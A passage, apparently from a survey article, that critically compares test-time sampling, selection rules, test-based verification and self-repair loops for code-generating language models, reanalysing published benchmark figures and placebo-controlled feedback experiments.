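Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, drew 5,000 samples per subtask from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Their system, GenCluster, forms clusters much as o1-ioi did but ranks them by tournament. One program from each cluster plays about ten matches against representatives of randomly chosen other clusters, and gpt-oss-120b judges which program is better. GenCluster submits programs from the clusters with the most wins first.

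Nemotron-Cascade 2, a much smaller model from NVIDIA, combines sampling with feedback. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that it generates 40 programs per round for up to 50 rounds on each subtask. Each new round's prompt includes the earlier submissions, the judge's verdicts on them, and insights from other subtasks of the same problem. The samples are therefore not independent, so pass@k does not describe them.

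The total sample counts below use the six problems in each contest and the 39 subtasks that Samadi and colleagues count for 2025.

| System | Contest | Samples | Total samples | Result with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 2024 | 10,000 per problem or subtask | 60,000 or more | 213, 49th percentile |
| o3 | 2024 | 1,024 per problem | about 6,100 | 395.64, gold |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 500 per problem | 3,000 | gold |
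| GenCluster | 2025 | 5,000 per subtask | 195,000 | 446.75, gold |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 2025 | up to 2,000 per subtask | up to 78,000 | 439.28, gold |

The three gold-medal results from 2025 used numbers of samples that differ by a factor of up to 65, and the models also differ in compute per sample. Yang and colleagues report that Nemotron-Cascade 2 can reach a score of 507.66 within 5,000 samples. At 40 samples per round, 5,000 samples would take 125 rounds, so the higher score may have needed either larger rounds or more submissions than the contest allows.

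Submission limits also need checking when a paper compares systems with each other or with people. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) gives two methods the same limit of 50 judged submissions per problem, but separately reports how many programs one of them generates internally. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), the AI had one submission and no feedback, while the human contestants had up to 50 submissions and saw results after each.

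#### Which selection rules worked

Samadi and colleagues tried several rules on the same pool of 5,000 samples per subtask, always with 50 submissions per problem.

| Selection rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest cluster first | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Clusters ranked by agreement with the most common outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random program represents each cluster | 406.49 |
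| Tournament, program with longest reasoning represents each cluster | 446.75 |

Choosing the samples with the longest reasoning, as DeepSeek did after filtering, was worse than choosing at random, though it helped within a cluster. Starting with the largest cluster, which worked best for AlphaCode, did not improve results. Correct programs are rare on problems this hard, so the programs in the largest cluster may well share a common mistake. The figures come from a single pool of samples, so small differences between them mean little, but the tournament's lead of more than 90 points over the simpler rules is hard to attribute to chance.

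A better selection rule also lets a larger pool raise the score. GenCluster scored 332.27 with 50 samples per subtask and 446.75 with 5,000, whereas the expected score from random choice would not have changed. The gap between GenCluster's score and the score with unlimited submissions still widened as the pool grew. Generating the 5,000 samples per subtask took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the selection tournament took another 7.3 billion.

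### When extra samples stop helping or do harm

Suppose a system runs tests on its samples, submits a random one of those that pass, and submits nothing if none does. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, t the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and f the share of wrong programs that they accept. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that the chance of submitting a correct program from k samples is

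(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The first factor is the share of accepted programs that are correct, which does not change with more samples. The second is the chance that the tests accept at least one sample, which approaches 1 as k grows. Success therefore levels off at the first factor, a/s.

The table compares this with a perfect judge for an easier and a harder problem, using tests that accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones.

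| Samples (k) | p = 0.2, perfect judge | p = 0.2, tests | p = 0.01, perfect judge | p = 0.01, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 78.0% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 83.3% | 63.4% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 83.3% | 100% | 16.8% |

The same tests are adequate for the easier problem but nearly useless for the harder one, where wrong programs outnumber correct ones by 99 to 1. Once the tests accept one program, further samples for that problem add nothing. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, stopping at the first accepted program used 5 to 25% less of the budget and succeeded about as often.

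Tests or judges that reject correct programs lower success rates most when there are few samples. Iyengar examined an agent's attempts at 492 SWE-bench Verified issues, with an LLM estimating whether each fix was correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting only fixes rated above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no other attempt to submit when the LLM rejected a correct fix. The best policy was to skip the check with one attempt, use a lenient threshold with two, and use a stricter one with four or more.

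Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges, and taking nine votes instead of one changed the success rate by no more than 0.3 points. On a set of science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change added 4.8 points with 64 samples.

So far, a wrong submission has been no worse than none. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied cases where it is worse, as when a hidden bug reaches users. They sampled programs until one passed the original HumanEval tests or they reached a set limit, then used the stricter HumanEval+ tests to check whether the passing program was correct. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a set number of points, and no program scored 0.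 When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit was five samples or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though the samples were free.

The worked example shows why. With a loss of 4 points, an accepted program is worth +0.17 points on average for the easier problem and −3.16 for the harder one. The first few samples mostly settle the easy problems, so later samples go to the hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

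Stroebl and colleagues also found that among programs that pass the tests, those from weaker models are more often wrong. If a weak model's passing programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, no number of samples will let the weak model catch up. Iyengar reports the seemingly opposite result that wrong programs from stronger models pass more often. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, to 31% for GPT-4o.

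The two papers measure different rates, although Iyengar presents this as a replication. Stroebl and colleagues mainly report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. As models improve, the first rate can fall while the second rises. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and only 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. A better model's accepted programs are therefore more likely to be correct, even though the same tests catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

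## Repair rounds compared with fresh samples

When a program fails its tests, a system can use its next model call to draw a fresh sample or repair the program. Systems that always repair usually score higher after several rounds than after one attempt. To find out whether the repairs were worth the extra model calls, evaluators have to compare them with the same number of fresh samples.

### How a repair loop runs

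Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, include an example in which the task is to find two missing corners of a square from the other two. A loop handles it in five steps:

1. The model writes a program from the problem statement.
2. Evaluation software runs the program on tests. Given the corners (0, 0) and (0, 1), this program prints (1, 1) and (1, 0), but the expected answer is (−1, 1) and (−1, 0).
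3. The software builds a new prompt from the problem statement, the failed program and the error.
4. The model explains the mistake and writes a corrected program. In the example, GPT-4 noticed that the program ignored the required counter-clockwise order and suggested swapping two signs.
5. The software tests the new program. If it fails, the loop returns to step 3, until a program passes or the allowed number of attempts runs out.

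Some repair loops show the model only its latest program, while others include every earlier one. A loop can also branch, with several initial programs and several repairs of each.

### What "pass@1" means after several rounds

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) ran loops of up to five attempts on HumanEval and MBPP and reported "cumulative pass@1" after each round. For Llama 3.3 70B on HumanEval, this score was 82.9% after the first attempt, then 89.6%, 90.9%, 92.7% and 93.3% after each of the next four.

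Only the first figure is a pass@1. The last one counts a problem as solved if any of up to five attempts passed the tests, so the comparable figure for fresh samples is pass@5. A cumulative score also cannot fall, because the loop stops once a program passes. Arimbur found that repair raised the scores of all seven models on both benchmarks, but five fresh samples would almost certainly have raised them too.

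The loop used the benchmark's own scoring tests, so the system learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded and effectively had up to five submissions per problem. The error messages could also reveal a test's input or expected output. Arimbur's first prompt left out the three tests that MBPP normally shows the model, so a repair prompt could supply that missing information. This may partly explain why repair gained 16 to 30 points on MBPP but only 5 to 17 on HumanEval.

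Other loops, such as *FLARE* (Yao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), use only public tests and submit one final program to the hidden tests. In FLARE, a small separate model ranks the lines of a failed program by how likely they are to contain the bug. The main model then writes one revision for each of the ten most suspicious lines, and the revision that passes the most public tests goes into the next iteration.

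The table shows FLARE's results with GPT-4o-mini on 175 LiveCodeBench problems. The program counts include the initial program and apply when no revision passes early.

| Iteration limit | Most programs per problem | Reported "Pass@1" | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 56.57% | 99 |
| 5 | 51 | 65.14% | 114 |
| 7 | 71 | 65.71% | 115 |
| 9 | 91 | 66.86% | 117 |

GPT-4o-mini alone scored 44.00% with one program per problem. FLARE labels its results pass@1 in every row, although the sampling budget triples across the rows. The label is accurate in that the system submits only one program to the hidden tests, but that program may be the best of 91, so the score is closer to 1@91 than to an ordinary pass@1.

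A repair loop that uses public tests can also stop too early, on a wrong program that happens to pass them. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared up to eight rounds of repair with the same number of parallel samples on 167 LiveCodeBench problems, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller open models. When the repair prompts contained errors from public tests only, parallel sampling was consistently better. When the prompts also contained errors from the hidden tests, repair caught up for two of the three models.

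The second result shows what repair could achieve with excellent feedback, but that feedback depends on hidden tests, which no user would have. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this and use the setup only to measure repair's full potential.

### Repair without any tests

A repair round can lower the score if only the model itself checks the programs. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve the 164 HumanEval problems and then, in a second call, to check and rewrite each answer. The model solved 95.1% of the problems after the first call but 66.5% after the second, because it fixed 4 programs and broke 51.

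The prompt caused most of the damage because it always required a final function, which led the model to rewrite programs that already worked. With a prompt that did not force a rewrite, the second call fixed two programs, broke none and raised the score to 96.3%.

The starting score also matters. Let c be the share of programs that are correct before the round, r the share of wrong programs that the round repairs, and d the share of correct programs that it damages. The round raises the score only if

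(1 − c) × r > c × d

or, equivalently, if c is below r/(r + d). The forced rewrite repaired 4 of 8 wrong programs and damaged 51 of 156 correct ones, so r was 0.50 and d was 0.33. At those rates it would help only a model that starts below about 60%. The estimate of r rests on eight programs, so the threshold is rough, but 95.1% is far above it.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured how often repair rounds break correct programs and fix wrong ones. They started from human submissions to 20 contest problems and asked a model to fix bugs for up to 100 rounds, without running tests or showing it earlier versions. In one setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and made one small edit per round at temperature 0. Each round broke 29% of the correct programs and fixed 6% of the wrong ones. At those rates, another round lowers the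 share of correct programs whenever that share is above about 17%.

The same model did less harm when it rewrote the whole file. Starting from wrong programs, it repaired 10% of wrong programs per round and damaged 7% of correct ones. In many chains of edits, the model eventually kept adding and removing the same changes.

A loop that tests every program and stops at the first one that passes avoids this damage if the tests are correct. Results from blind loops and tested loops are therefore poor evidence about each other.

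### The score a loop has to beat

Suppose each sample has a 40% chance of solving a problem, and a loop with three calls solves 70% of problems. The loop seems to gain 30 points. But three fresh samples, checked by the same tests, would solve

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 0.784

or 78.4%. The loop is 8.4 points worse than the simpler method. If both of its repairs are equally likely to succeed, each one works about 29% of the time, while a fresh sample works 40% of the time.

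This calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model solves half of the problems with 80% of its samples and never solves the rest with a fresh sample. One sample still solves 40% on average, but the comparison changes:

| | Every problem at 40% | Half at 80%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Three fresh samples | 78.4% | 49.6% |
| Three-call loop | 70.0% | 70.0% |
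| Loop's lead over fresh samples | −8.4 points | +20.4 points |

In the mixed benchmark, fresh samples cannot solve most of the problems left after one failure. A second fresh sample solves only 13% of the problems left, and a third solves 3% of the rest. Even a mediocre repair method would do better. Pass@1 alone does not determine pass@k, so evaluators have to measure the fresh-sample score.

Both methods should also be allowed to stop at their first success. In the benchmark where every problem is at 40%, the loop averages about 2.02 calls per problem. Fresh sampling averages 1.96 if it stops at the first passing program, but makes three if it always draws the full set. An evaluator who lets only the loop stop early would wrongly conclude that repair saves a third of the calls.

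### More starting programs or more repairs

Olausson and colleagues varied how they split a fixed budget between initial programs and repairs. They tested Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all released by 2023, on HumanEval and 300 APPS problems. The system drew between 1 and 25 initial programs. If none passed, it made between 1 and 10 repairs of each.

Ten initial programs with one repair each make up to 20 programs, so the researchers compared this configuration with 20 fresh samples. They used the benchmark's full set of tests to produce the error messages and to score both methods.

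| Configuration for GPT-4 on APPS | Most programs | Score relative to the same number of fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 initial programs, 1 repair each | 20 | 1.05 times |
| 2 initial programs, 10 repairs each | 22 | 0.97 times |

These are ratios, so the first row means a 5% relative gain, not five percentage points. The two configurations have similar budgets, but only the one with more initial programs beat fresh sampling. For all the models, adding initial programs improved repair's performance relative to fresh sampling, while adding more repairs of each program generally did not help enough to justify the extra samples. The researchers suggest that a larger set of initial programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right.

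On APPS, GPT-4's best repair configuration beat fresh samples by 8%, while GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only with the largest numbers of initial programs. On HumanEval, the best gains from repair were 10% for Code Llama and 3% for GPT-3.5, which already solved nearly all of the problems.

Counting only programs makes repair look better than it is, because the model also writes an explanation with each repair. Olausson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the number of tokens the model generated. The main trends were the same, but repair looked somewhat less useful when the system worked on one program at a time and stopped at the first success, especially where fresh samples already did well. This count excludes prompt tokens, and prompts are longer for repairs.

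The gains are small enough for the estimation method to matter. To save money, the researchers generated one large set of programs and repairs per problem, starting from 50 initial programs, and repeatedly drew smaller sets from it "with replacement". If one small set could contain the same program twice, the method would underestimate both scores, as the shortcut for pass@k does. The effect would be larger for the 20 fresh samples than for the ten initial programs in the repair configuration, so some of the 5% gain could come from the method. The researchers acknowledge a risk of statistical artefacts and say they kept the repair configurations well below the size of the full set.

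### Ten calls for each method

KernelBench (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 250 tasks in which a model rewrites part of a machine-learning program to run faster on a graphics processor. Its three levels cover single operations, short sequences of operations and whole model architectures. A task counts as solved if the new code is correct and faster than the standard PyTorch version.

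Each method had ten model calls per task. One method drew ten independent samples. The other refined a single program over ten turns, and a task counted as solved if the program from any turn qualified. The three variants of refinement gave the model its previous program alone, that program with compiler and test results, or that program with those results and measurements of its speed.

| Model and level | Ten fresh samples | Previous program only | With test results | With test results and speed |
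|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, level 1 | 5% | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, level 1 | 11% | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, level 2 | 3% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, level 2 | 14% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, level 3 | 1% | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, level 3 | 14% | 14% | 22% | 14% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that refinement was more effective in five of the six cases. That count compares the best of three refinement variants in each case with a single sampling method, which gives refinement three chances to do better. When the model receives only its previous program, refinement does better in one case, ties in one and does worse in four. Each of the two variants that include test results does better in four cases, ties in one and does worse in one. The advantage therefore holds for a fixed variant, as long as the model receives test results.

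Many of the differences are small. Levels 1 and 2 have 100 tasks each and level 3 has 50, so DeepSeek-V3's lead of 22% to 14% on level 3 is four tasks. Fresh samples had their clearest advantage with DeepSeek-V3 on level 2, where they solved at least twice as many tasks as any form of refinement.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the largest gains in the paper. Its score on level 2 rose from 36% with one attempt to 72% after ten turns with full feedback. The researchers did not draw ten fresh samples from this model because its interface had no temperature setting. Ten fresh samples would probably also have scored above 36%, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from repair.

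### Five repairs or five samples

Arimbur compared the two methods on HumanEval with four newer models. The repair loop made up to five attempts at temperature 0. The other method drew five independent samples at temperature 0.8 and was scored by pass@5. Both methods were scored with the same tests, but only the repair loop received the tests' error messages.

The first four columns of figures below come from the paper. The last column is an estimate of how many tokens sampling would have used if it had stopped at the first success.

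| Model | Repair, up to five attempts | Five samples (pass@5) | Tokens for repair | Tokens for five samples | Estimated tokens for sampling with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 | 101,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 | 78,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 | 101,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 | 66,000 |

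Arimbur concludes that repair is "always more token-efficient", with savings of 11 to 54%. Judging by the token counts, however, the sampling method drew all five samples for every problem, even when the first one passed. For Llama 3.3 70B, this means 820 calls at about 282 tokens each. If sampling had stopped at the first success, it would have made at most about 276 calls, and the reported total would work out to more than 800 tokens per call. That is implausible, because the repair calls averaged only about 475 tokens despite their longer prompts.

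The repair loop stopped at its first success and made only 236 calls. The estimates in the last column assume that sampling also stops at its first success. They also assume that a first sample passes as often as the first greedy attempt and, to be cautious, that sampling uses all five samples whenever the first one fails. Under these assumptions, repair would use 44 to 92% more tokens than sampling for all four models. Most or all of the reported saving therefore comes from applying this stopping rule only to repair.

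Early stopping would not change pass@5, so the comparison of success rates is still valid. Repair scored higher than fresh samples for two models, the same for one, and lower for the smallest. The leads are only four problems for Llama 3.3 70B and six for Scout, and each repair score comes from a single run. In a separate experiment in the same paper, Llama 3.3 70B scored 87.8% after two repairs with the same basic prompt that had produced 90.9% in the main experiment. These two runs differ by five problems, which is more than the model's lead over fresh samples.

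The methods also differed in temperature. Arimbur acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of error messages from that of greedy decoding, and that running repair at a higher temperature would have been fairer.

### When each method works better

After a failure, the better choice between a repair and a fresh sample is the one more likely to succeed on that problem, allowing for any difference in compute. The choice is difficult because problems where repair works are often also easy to solve with another sample. In experiments by Olausson and colleagues, GPT-4's repairs passed 28.8% of the time on introductory APPS problems but 8.6% on competition problems, where fresh samples also fail more often.

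*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* found a strong link between repair success and fresh-sample success in newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each task, the researchers drew five initial programs and tried to repair the failures. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the other initial programs had already passed. On those tasks, a system that drew all five samples would not have needed repair. Repair would add the most on tasks where every fresh sample fails, but it rarely succeeded there.

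#### The strength of the model

Stronger models tend to gain more from repair. In Arimbur's comparison, only the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, did worse with repair over five attempts than with five fresh samples. The paper presents its results as an update to the earlier finding that repair does little for weak models, since even this model's score rose over the five attempts. However, its lower score with repair than with fresh samples is in line with the earlier finding.

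FLARE shows a similar pattern on LiveCodeBench. Yao and colleagues compared it with drawing ten fresh samples and keeping the one that passed the most public tests. Fresh samples scored higher with Qwen3-8B, the smallest model (49.14% to 46.86%). FLARE scored higher with the other four models, by 1.7 to 9.2 points. The largest lead was with GLM-5.1, a 2026 model (86.86% to 77.71%).

FLARE could generate up to 51 programs per problem, while the sampling method always drew ten. FLARE used only about 12% more tokens on average because it often stopped early. As in Arimbur's experiment, sampling would have used fewer tokens if it had also stopped early.

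How much a model gains from repair rounds may depend on its training as well as its size. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that the reasoning models it tested, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, improved steadily over successive rounds, while the other models levelled off early.

#### The information in the feedback

Repair has a clear advantage when an error message contains information missing from the original prompt. When Arimbur ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 LiveCodeBench problems, it solved none on the first attempt, partly because of the required input and output format. After repairs, it solved eight. Fresh samples from the same prompt would probably have repeated many of the format errors.

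Error messages that point to a specific fault help models repair code more than a wrong output does. In Arimbur's tests on HumanEval, models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. On KernelBench, DeepSeek-R1 produced working code within ten turns for more than 90% of the tasks on the first two levels, and almost all of the remaining failures were programs that ran but gave wrong results.

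Repair guided by test results alone may not beat fresh samples. When Yao and colleagues removed the ranking of suspicious lines from FLARE, leaving only the test feedback, GPT-4o-mini's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 65.14% to 58.29%, below the 63.43% reached with ten fresh samples. Experiments that hold the number of attempts fixed and change only the feedback measure its value more directly.

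#### The size of the budget and the variety of programs

Olausson and colleagues found little or no benefit from repair when the budget allowed only a few calls. The benefit grew somewhat with larger budgets, but they used those budgets to generate more initial programs, with one repair each. Later repairs in a long chain add less. In Arimbur's experiments, the first two of four repairs accounted for 76 to 95% of the total gain.

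One reason is that models often return the same program when asked to repair it. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, 38% of the programs that never recovered stayed the same through ten repair attempts, and the share was 49% when the prompt included the full history. Including the history did not improve the recovery rate overall, and it lowered the rate by 7.5 points on competition problems from APPS.

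Gu and colleagues found the same lack of variety on LiveCodeBench, where programs from successive rounds resembled one another more than parallel samples did. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote identical code in the fifth, seventh and eighth rounds. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did not reduce Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy, which suggests that the earlier solutions themselves limited the model's accuracy more than the length of the prompt did.

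A system can avoid long chains of repairs by switching back to fresh samples. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) fits an exponential curve to the declining benefit of successive repairs. Once the curve indicates that the benefit has fallen by a set percentage, the system discards the failed programs and starts again from the original problem statement.

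## What feedback adds beyond another attempt

A repair round gives the model another attempt, its failed program and some information about the failure. If the score rises, any of the three could be the reason. Comparing repair with an equal number of fresh samples shows which method scores higher but not why. For example, the information might help, while including the failed program hurts enough to cancel the benefit.

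Drug trials deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. For code repair, the equivalent is a prompt that resembles feedback but contains no details of what went wrong. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared four kinds of retry:

| Condition | What the retry prompt adds to the original task |
|---|---|
| Blind resampling | Nothing |
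| Placebo | The failed program and a notice that it is incorrect |
| Feedback | The failed program, a failing input, and the expected and actual outputs |
| Reflection | The same as feedback, plus an instruction to explain the failure before rewriting |

The gain from blind resampling over no retry measures the value of another attempt. The difference between the placebo and blind resampling measures the effect of seeing the failed program, and the difference between feedback and the placebo measures the value of the test output.

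### Four kinds of retry on MBPP+

Verma tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model, on the 378 tasks of MBPP+. Each model first wrote one program per task with greedy decoding, and all four conditions started from the failures in that first pass. In each condition, the model had up to eight more attempts at every task it had failed, at a temperature of 0.8, and stopped at the first success.

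The table gives the share of tasks solved within these nine attempts. Verma labels the scores pass@1, but they are cumulative, like those of the repair loops in the previous section.

| Model size | No retry | Blind resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

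For the 1.5B model, blind resampling gains 18.3 points over no retry, while retrying with feedback gains 12.2. The extra attempts add 18.3 points in both cases, but showing the model its failed program takes away 6.1, and the test output adds nothing. Of the 164 tasks the model failed at first, it later solved 69 with blind resampling and 46 with feedback.

Showing the model its failed program lowered its score by 6.9 points at 3B, and the drops at 3B and 1.5B were both statistically significant. At 7B, no condition differed significantly from blind resampling. The test output never improved significantly on the placebo, although its 2.6-point gain at 3B amounts to ten tasks and could be real. Feedback did this poorly even though it had the advantage of using failing inputs from the same tests that Verma used for scoring.

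Verma's abstract reports that blind resampling uses 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer tokens, a range that comes from the comparison with reflection. Compared with plain feedback, it generated about half as many tokens with the 1.5B model (63,000 against 129,000) and only about 10% fewer with the larger models. These counts exclude prompt tokens.

### Anchoring

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to make small changes to it instead of trying a different approach. To measure this, Verma scored how similar the text of each attempt was to the one before it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average similarity was 0.30 to 0.38 higher when the model saw its program than under blind resampling. Between 33% and 68% of the retries in which the model saw its program were near-copies, with a similarity above 0.95, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries.

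Reflection reduced the similarity somewhat, and it scored at least as well as the placebo and feedback at every model size. At 7B, it beat blind resampling by only 0.8 points, which was not significant, and it used 2.5 times as many tokens.

A longer prompt might also distract a small model, whatever it contains. To check this, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt and found no significant change. This evidence is indirect because the scores show that Verma added the examples to first attempts, not retries.

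Verma repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder, a model from another developer, and with a version of the 1.5B Qwen model not compressed to 4-bit precision. The table gives the penalty for seeing the failed program, which is how far the placebo fell short of blind resampling. The last column divides this penalty by the share of tasks the model initially failed.

| Model | Solved on first attempt | Penalty over all tasks | Penalty over tasks failed at first |
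|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 points | 17 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18 |
| Qwen 1.5B, 4-bit | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 6 |

The penalty across all tasks falls as first attempts improve, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma argues that larger models anchor about as strongly as smaller ones but lose less from it, because their failed programs are better starting points.

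This correlation is partly arithmetic, since a model that solves more tasks at first has fewer left on which to lose points. Over only the tasks that each model failed, the correlation drops to about 0.6. The penalty is then similar for the four weakest configurations and smaller only for the two strongest. Verma's explanation may still be right, but the evidence for it comes mainly from those two configurations.

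### Whether facts about the failure help

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used a similar design on harder cases and found that information about the failure did help. The experiment tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. It covered 290 task-model pairs in which all eight earlier samples had failed the public tests. Each condition allowed four new attempts, and a pair counted as solved if at least one passed both the public and the hidden tests.

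The "facts" in the table are up to six public tests that the program failed. The placebo replaced them with the same number of generic statements about requirements.

| What the model saw besides the task | Pairs solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and facts | 26 |
| Facts only | 15 |
| Failed program and placebo statements | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

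Showing the model only its failed program produced significantly worse results than blind resampling. The prompts with a program also told the model, "Your solution failed the tests. Write a corrected, different solution." To test whether this instruction caused the decline, İşcan ran a sixth condition with the instruction but no program. The model solved 23 pairs in that condition, so most of the decline came from the program or from the length it added to the prompt.

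Adding real facts to the failed program solved 15 more pairs than adding placebo statements, a significant difference. The facts offset the harm of showing the program but brought no gain over blind resampling. The two leading conditions shared only six solved pairs, and each solved another 20 that the other did not. Two batches of blind samples would also solve partly different tasks, so this small overlap doesn't show that the conditions complement each other.

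#### Why the two results differ

Verma mentions earlier placebo-controlled work on models of this size and suggests that the benefit of feedback content disappears once the comparison includes blind resampling. Including blind resampling cannot explain the disappearance, because İşcan's experiment also included it, and adding a third condition does not change the difference between the other two.

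Other differences between the experiments could matter more. Verma retried every task that failed once. The model could easily solve many of these on a second attempt, so details of the failure would add little there. İşcan kept only pairs that had failed eight times. İşcan's prompts also listed up to six failed tests and showed the program that had passed the most public tests, so the model often had a better program to work from.

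İşcan's result may also be partly luck. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, three were solved only with the placebo and one only with the facts. İşcan then looked at pairs where the failed program already passed at least a third of the public tests. In the original data, the failed program with facts solved ten more of these pairs than blind resampling. On 69 such pairs with new samples, it solved six more than blind resampling, which was not a significant difference. It solved only one more than the placebo.

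İşcan (2026) reports another null result in *Form, Not Content?*. On 40 hard pairs, prompts with error information produced 10 solutions that passed the public tests, and placebo prompts produced 12. Training small add-on modules on error information gave 8 solutions, the same as no training, while training them on scrambled information gave 10. These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but İşcan's later results are closer to Verma's than to the original finding.

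Feedback can also help for reasons unrelated to the particular failure. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) studied programs that control a simulated robot arm. They took 252 failed programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model and allowed five retries, each starting from the original scene. Their main form of feedback named the type of error and gave short instructions, such as "grasp the object before lifting it", but did not include the failed program.

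| Retry method | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 68.3% |
| Feedback matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Feedback from a different type of failure | 86.1% |
| The same fixed advice every time | 86.1% |
| Matched feedback and an instruction to edit the failed program | 21.4% |

Feedback clearly beat blind resampling here, but advice about a different failure worked just as well. The model apparently lacked general guidance about the task, which the researchers could have given it from the start. When they did so in a separate experiment, success on the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, although they also reworded the instruction. General advice can hurt when it doesn't fit the task. On one task that required grasping a nut by its rim, feedback to grasp objects at the centre recovered 82.5% of failures, while blind resampling recovered 97.5%.

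### Editing only the suspicious lines

Test results can also direct a repair to the part of a program most likely to contain the fault. Jha (2026, *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*) tested whether this works better than writing a new program. The main experiment used 488 failed programs that three open models with 26 to 32 billion parameters wrote for problems in HumanEval+, MBPP+ and part of LiveCodeBench.

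The method scores each line by how closely running it is associated with failing tests. If *f* failing tests and *p* passing tests run the line, and *F* tests fail in total, its score is

suspicion = f / √(F × (f + p))

Suppose two tests fail and eight pass. A line that only the two failing tests run scores 2/√(2 × 2), or 1. A line that all ten tests run scores 2/√(2 × 10), or about 0.45. The system removes the highest-scoring lines and prompts the model to fill the gap.

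With the public tests alone, this method could locate a fault in only 44 of the 488 programs (9.0%). Most often, the obstacle was that the program passed every public test and failed only hidden ones (212 programs), which left no visible failure to trace. In many others, every test ran most of the lines, so those lines had the same score. Jha also tried a stronger set of tests that included hidden ones. With these, the method located a fault in 177 programs, which became the basis of the main comparison.

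Each method had 16 attempts per program. The placebo was an edit of the same length at a random place in the code.

| Method | Attempts that succeeded | Programs fixed within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh program | 10.1% | 27.8% |
| Edit at the suspicious lines | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Edit at a random place | 1.1% | 1.1% |

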